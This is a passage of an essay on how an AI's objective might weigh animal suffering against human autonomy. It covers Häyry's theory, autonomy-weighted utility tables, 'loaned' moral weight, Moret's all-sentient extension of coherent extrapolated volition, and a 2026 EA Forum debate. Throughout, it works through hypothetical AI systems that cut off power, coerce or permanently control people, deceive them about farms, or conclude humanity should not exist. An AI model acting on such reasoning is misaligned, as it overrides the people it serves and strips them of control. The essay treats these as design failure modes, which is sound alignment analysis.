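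How much freedom people keep depends on how responsibility for suffering is defined. A narrow definition might assign it to whoever made the last free human choice. People could then do whatever they like to animals, and the AI would help if its other job required it. Under a broad definition, an AI that supplies a country's electricity shares responsibility for whatever people do with it, so it would have a reason to cut off the hen farms or to supply them only on conditions. The AI would leave alone only the suffering that people caused without its help, so a broad definition would protect people less as the AI ran more of the economy and fewer of them could act without its involvement.

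### Häyry's two needs

Both of those objectives protect human choices by leaving something out of the calculation. A designer could instead make the calculation count taking away people's control over their lives as bad in itself. The closest model in moral philosophy is a version of negative utilitarianism that Häyry (2023) developed in *Exit Duty Generator*, partly to avoid the world destruction argument.

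Häyry proposes two fundamental needs: not to suffer, and not to have one's autonomy "dwarfed". He holds that frustrating one is as bad as frustrating the other, and that neither need depends on the other. Happiness doesn't count, and neither do wants that society creates, such as a new smartphone every other year. Whether anyone has a duty to act depends on the answers to a series of questions, which are applied to caged hens in the table.

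| Question | Caged hens |
|---|---|
| Does the practice frustrate a fundamental need? | Yes |
| Can those affected direct their own lives? | Hens can, at least by instinct |
| Have they accepted the frustration? | Nothing suggests it, so assume not |
| Can they help themselves? | No, so others have an initial duty to help |
| Would helping frustrate somebody else's fundamental need? | Perhaps, if farmers lose autonomy |

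If the last answer is no, the duty still applies. If it is yes, Häyry refers the case to a wider ethical inquiry that draws on logic, common sense and proportionality. He doesn't add up the two sides, because he doubts that anyone can reliably measure and compare suffering, let alone suffering and autonomy together.

The theory firmly protects people from forced extinction. Häyry's counterpart to R. N. Smart's weapon is a Big Red Button. Existence frustrates people's needs, but if humankind collectively accepts this, nobody has a duty to push the button. Dissenters may end their own lives but not anyone else's. Häyry thinks voluntary extinction would be rational and would argue for it, but he would not compel people.

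He extends some of this protection to animals. They generally try to stay alive, which may amount to an autonomous will to survive, so he opposes making them extinct to end their suffering. He also suspects that what wild animals do to one another may be none of our business. An AI that followed this theory would therefore have much less reason to eliminate wild animals than one that only minimized suffering.

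Häyry's theory protects farming far less than it protects human life and self-government. He thinks that everyone has a powerful initial duty to become vegan "or something similar". He concedes that an autonomy-based need to eat meat might require him to defer the case, but he puts the burden of proof on people who want to go on using animals. He also accepts that others may restrict a person's self-rule when it threatens innocent third parties.

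Häyry supports the theory mainly by showing that it matches his own judgements about controversial cases, which will persuade only people who share them. Its greater weakness as a design for an AI is that it would defer most of the cases that matter here, because almost any limit on farming reduces somebody's control over his life. Häyry deliberately leaves open how the inquiry should go, but the designer has to tell the AI who conducts it and what happens to the hens in the meantime.

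If people decide whether farming continues, those who benefit from it have a say, and the hens stay in their cages until the decision is made. If the AI decides, people lose control of the decision. The burden of proof could matter just as much, because an AI that applied it literally to farmers might close every farm until they had made their case.

### Autonomy as a cost and as a priority

A designer who wanted to avoid deferral could put lost autonomy into the objective as a number. Häyry would object to the arithmetic, but an optimizer needs some way to rank its options. All the numbers in the table are invented. The table gives a unit of lost autonomy the same weight as a unit of animal suffering and leaves out human suffering.

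| Plan | Animal suffering | Autonomy lost | Total | Total with 100 times as many animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Offer substitutes | 60 | 0 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Ban cages | 40 | 5 | 45 | 4,005 |
| Ban animal farming | 20 | 20 | 40 | 2,020 |
| Control people permanently | 5 | 90 | 95 | 590 |

With the original number of animals, the AI bans farming but rejects permanent control because it would take away far too much autonomy. With 100 times as many animals, it chooses permanent control by a wide margin, because it adds up suffering and lost freedom. The autonomy term therefore gives people substantial protection when few animals are at stake, but very little once the AI counts insects. The AI leaves in place only the suffering it could not prevent without taking away too much autonomy.

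If autonomy has absolute priority, the AI first finds the plans that take the least autonomy and considers suffering only to choose among them. It would offer substitutes in both columns, however many animals there were. But real plans rarely take exactly the same amount of autonomy. Selling substitutes might have a one in a billion chance of putting one unwilling farmer out of business. The AI would then have to leave people alone, even though this would result in 40 more units of suffering in the smaller case. To prevent this, the designer would have to choose a size or probability below which the AI ignores losses of autonomy.

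An AI that minimizes the total loss of autonomy would also have a new reason to interfere with people, because humans constantly take autonomy from one another as employers, parents, officials and criminals. Like an AI that minimizes coercion, it might threaten some people to protect others.

An AI that minimizes the loss of autonomy might conclude that it would be better if there were no people. Suppose that each living person loses one unit of autonomy a year, that a person who is killed loses 1,000 units, and that the population stays constant. If humanity survives, then after 1,000 years it will have lost as much autonomy as it would if everyone were killed today, and the total will keep growing. Giving autonomy absolute priority makes this worse, because no other value could count against the killing.

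Häyry writes that the longer people stay around, the more pain, anguish and dwarfed autonomy there will be. In his theory, no one has a duty to press the button because people accept this increase. A designer who sums the two needs but leaves out acceptance removes the part that made the theory safe. She could instead count only the autonomy that the AI takes away. Joint causes would still be a problem, but probably a smaller one, since most of the losses she worries about would come directly from the AI's threats, lies and locked gates.

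The designer also has to decide whose autonomy counts. If hens have autonomy, as Häyry allows, cages deprive them of it for most of their lives, and an AI that gave all autonomy absolute priority might close the farms for that reason alone. To protect farmers, the designer would have to limit the priority to human autonomy. The AI would then leave in place all the suffering that people would not voluntarily stop causing.

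### Loaned moral weight

The writer who set out the thought experiment about ants takes a different approach, giving animals no weight of their own in the AI's objective. He compares the AI to a parent who is kind to goldfish because their child loves them. If the child comes to prefer cats, the parent no longer has that reason to be kind to the goldfish. Likewise, animals would have only what he calls "loaned" moral weight for an AI whose only final goal was human well-being. The AI would look after them because people cared about them, and only for as long as people did.

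He says that the collective well-being of all humans is the only final goal he has found that would reliably keep an AI from killing or disempowering everyone. He argues that an AI that cares about anything people don't will sometimes disagree with them, and that a very powerful AI would win. Another participant replied that concern for every sentient being is a value, unlike a taste for ice cream, and that an AI that shares human values should share this one.

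He answered with a hypothetical case in which a starship's AI meets 10<sup>33</sup> simulated alien minds. The aliens ask for directions to Earth so that they can strip-mine it, which would kill about 10<sup>10</sup> people. If each alien had a weight above 10<sup>−23</sup>, the aliens would outweigh humanity and the AI should give them directions. He wants the AI to withdraw the aliens' weight as soon as they ask.

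The main attraction of loaned weight is that animals can never have more weight than people choose to lend them, however many animals there are. Suppose that everyone starts with a weight of 1, and a tenth of the world's 8 billion people lend a fifth of theirs to chickens. Chickens as a group then have the weight of 160 million people, or 2% of the total. If farmers double their flocks, each bird's weight halves and the group still has 2%. Under every objective that weights animals individually, by contrast, enough animals can outweigh human interests.

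The AI might still restrict farming, for example where better cages would cost shoppers almost nothing and matter a great deal to people who give weight to hens' interests. That would be a conflict between people, as in ordinary politics. The objective would protect humans as a group from having animals' interests imposed on them, but it wouldn't protect every farmer. It would also allow any suffering that people, on balance, were content to allow, which at present includes most factory farming.

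If "well-being" means how people feel, the AI could deal with concern about hens by hiding the farms or by persuading people to stop worrying. The proposal describes a similar case. If people believed that everyone should obey an invisible old man above the sky, the AI might try to give them the impression that it was showing his wishes due respect.

An AI that looked after people's feelings might also leave them comfortable but powerless. The intended definition is broader, with the AI ranking outcomes exactly as people collectively rank them. The hens' actual condition and people's control over their own lives would then matter to the AI as much as they matter to people.

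The starship example is a good argument for limiting the total weight outsiders can have, but a weaker argument for giving them no weight of their own, since hens pose no threat of invasion. A designer could reserve a fixed 2% of the total weight for animals, whether or not anyone wanted to lend it to them. The AI would then sometimes disagree with people, but breeding more animals could not increase the disagreement.

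### Including every sentient being

Moret objects that coherent extrapolated volition would leave animals dependent on human concern. Under this proposal, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a superintelligence should do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and had more time to reflect. Moret would extend it to all sentient beings, including future ones. The AI would build a detailed model of each being's mind, improve the model's knowledge and reasoning without altering the being itself, and act on the preferences that the improved models shared.

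Moret objects to an AI that extrapolates only human wishes by comparing it to one that extrapolates only men's wishes. Perhaps men would give women's interests equal weight if they thought about it for long enough, but nobody would accept the risk that they wouldn't if the AI could simply include women. He thinks the risk for animals is greater, because people tend to care most about those who resemble them and have already caused animals immense suffering for the sake of taste.

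The AI would count future beings' wishes only once those beings existed. If it could count them in advance, it might create huge numbers of digital minds with simple wishes and satisfy those wishes instead of anyone else's.

Yudkowsky objects that if animals were included, their extrapolated wishes might be strange or violent, since many animals are predators. Moret replies that the victims' wishes would count too, and that few desires are stronger than the desire to escape unbearable suffering. Yudkowsky also objects that including animals takes sides against people who don't want them included. Moret answers that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to be represented, and that excluding animals would be at least as unfair as excluding children or people who have never heard of AI. Yudkowsky also points out that including only humans is simpler. Moret replies that extrapolating only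 one person's wishes would be even simpler, but that this wouldn't make it a better choice.

Roman Yampolskiy's objection to the original proposal also applies to Moret's. He argues that an AI acting on the values of vastly improved versions of us in effect replaces us with them. Moret replies that the improved models only guide the AI and would have no good reason to want the originals dead. If they did favour enhancing real people or animals, the AI could do it gradually while preserving each individual's identity.

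Moret's answer is convincing for predators, but the same reasoning counts against farmers. The farmed chickens, fish, shrimps and insects alive at any moment outnumber humans by more than 60 to 1. The proposal looks for wishes that fit together rather than taking a simple vote, but if the suffering of prey counts heavily against a predator's wish to hunt, the suffering of hens also counts heavily against a farmer's wish to keep them in cages. Moret would presumably welcome that result.

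His proposal protects human choices only where the combined extrapolated wishes of all sentient beings allow it. If it worked as intended, very little human-caused suffering would remain. But humans would fare better than under an AI that only minimized suffering, because their wishes for freedom and a future would count, as would animals' wishes to go on living.

Moret is unsure whether anyone should try it. An AI that valued digital minds might create many of them and fail to notice that they were suffering. A mistake might lead it to maximize the opposite of what everyone wanted, and the more completely the original goal captured what matters, the worse that would be. People who wanted a human-only version might also resist, leaving animals worse off than if nobody had tried.

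### Whether AI that goes well for humans would go well for animals

With loaned weight, the fate of animals would depend on what people wanted for them once AI had made most things cheap. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to work out how to do the most good, debated a closely related statement from 23 to 29 March 2026: "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals" (EA Forum, *AGI & Animals Debate Week*, 2026). The wording in *Announcing* had included "probably", which the poll defined as a 70% chance.

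Users voted in the discussion thread, Tremlett (2026), by moving a slider. In *AGI & Animals*, Steven Rouk described the final vote as "a bit of a majority" for disagreement. He noticed one cluster of votes at mostly disagree, another at slightly agree, and a large gap around mostly agree.

The strongest argument for agreeing was about cost. The commenter OscarD argued that very cheap intelligence would remove today's trade-offs, so what people ultimately valued would matter most, and more people value animals' welfare than their suffering. Erich Grunewald added that meat is running out of room to become tastier or cheaper, while food made without animals has plenty. He compared animals' position to that of workers in the industrial revolution, which probably made many people worse off before it made them better off.

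The strongest argument on the other side was that AI might preserve the values that produced factory farming. Simon Eckerström Liedholm of the Wild Animal Initiative, whose post is among the forum's highlights in *Best of*, put the chance of a good outcome for animals at 30%, given a good outcome for humans. According to a summary in *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)*, his main reason is that the most likely way of aligning AI would lock in current human values, which permit enormous suffering. Elif Özdemir argued similarly in the discussion thread that humans have become much more capable over the centuries without becoming correspondingly kinder to animals, so there is little reason to expect a more capable AI serving human goals to be kinder by default.

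The argument from cost is stronger for farmed animals than for wild ones. Most people who buy eggs don't want hens to suffer, so a good enough substitute would give them what they want. But many people value wild nature as it is, including its predators. When another commenter asked OscarD about people spreading wild animals to other planets, he agreed that it "seems like a big risk". A participant in the same symposium suggested that people who cared little about wildlife might be better for animals than people who loved it, because they might limit its spread and use the resources for themselves. Jim Buhler voted 0% because he thinks nobody has good grounds for expecting either result.

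The vote is weak evidence about what will happen, because the voters chose to take part and interpreted the statement in different ways. Peter Wildeford pointed out that the statement could mean that whatever makes AI good for humans also makes it good for animals, or only that the two outcomes tend to occur together. The second reading would be enough for someone predicting the future of farming, but the designer of an AI with loaned weight needs to know whether the first is true, because she would be relying on human concern to protect animals.

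Tristan Katz distinguished between an AI that locks in people's present values and one that reasons from those values and removes their biases. A designer who uses loaned weight has to choose between these. If the weight comes from the concern people have for animals today, farms stay open for as long as most people accept them. If it comes from the concern people would have after long reflection, the AI could close farms that nearly everyone wants to keep and justify this by telling the owners that they would agree after such reflection.

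Federica Monte asked in the same thread whether things would have gone well if people lost their autonomy to an AI that ended factory farming. Anyone who thinks AI goes well for humans only if they remain in charge would have to say no, however much farmed animals benefited.
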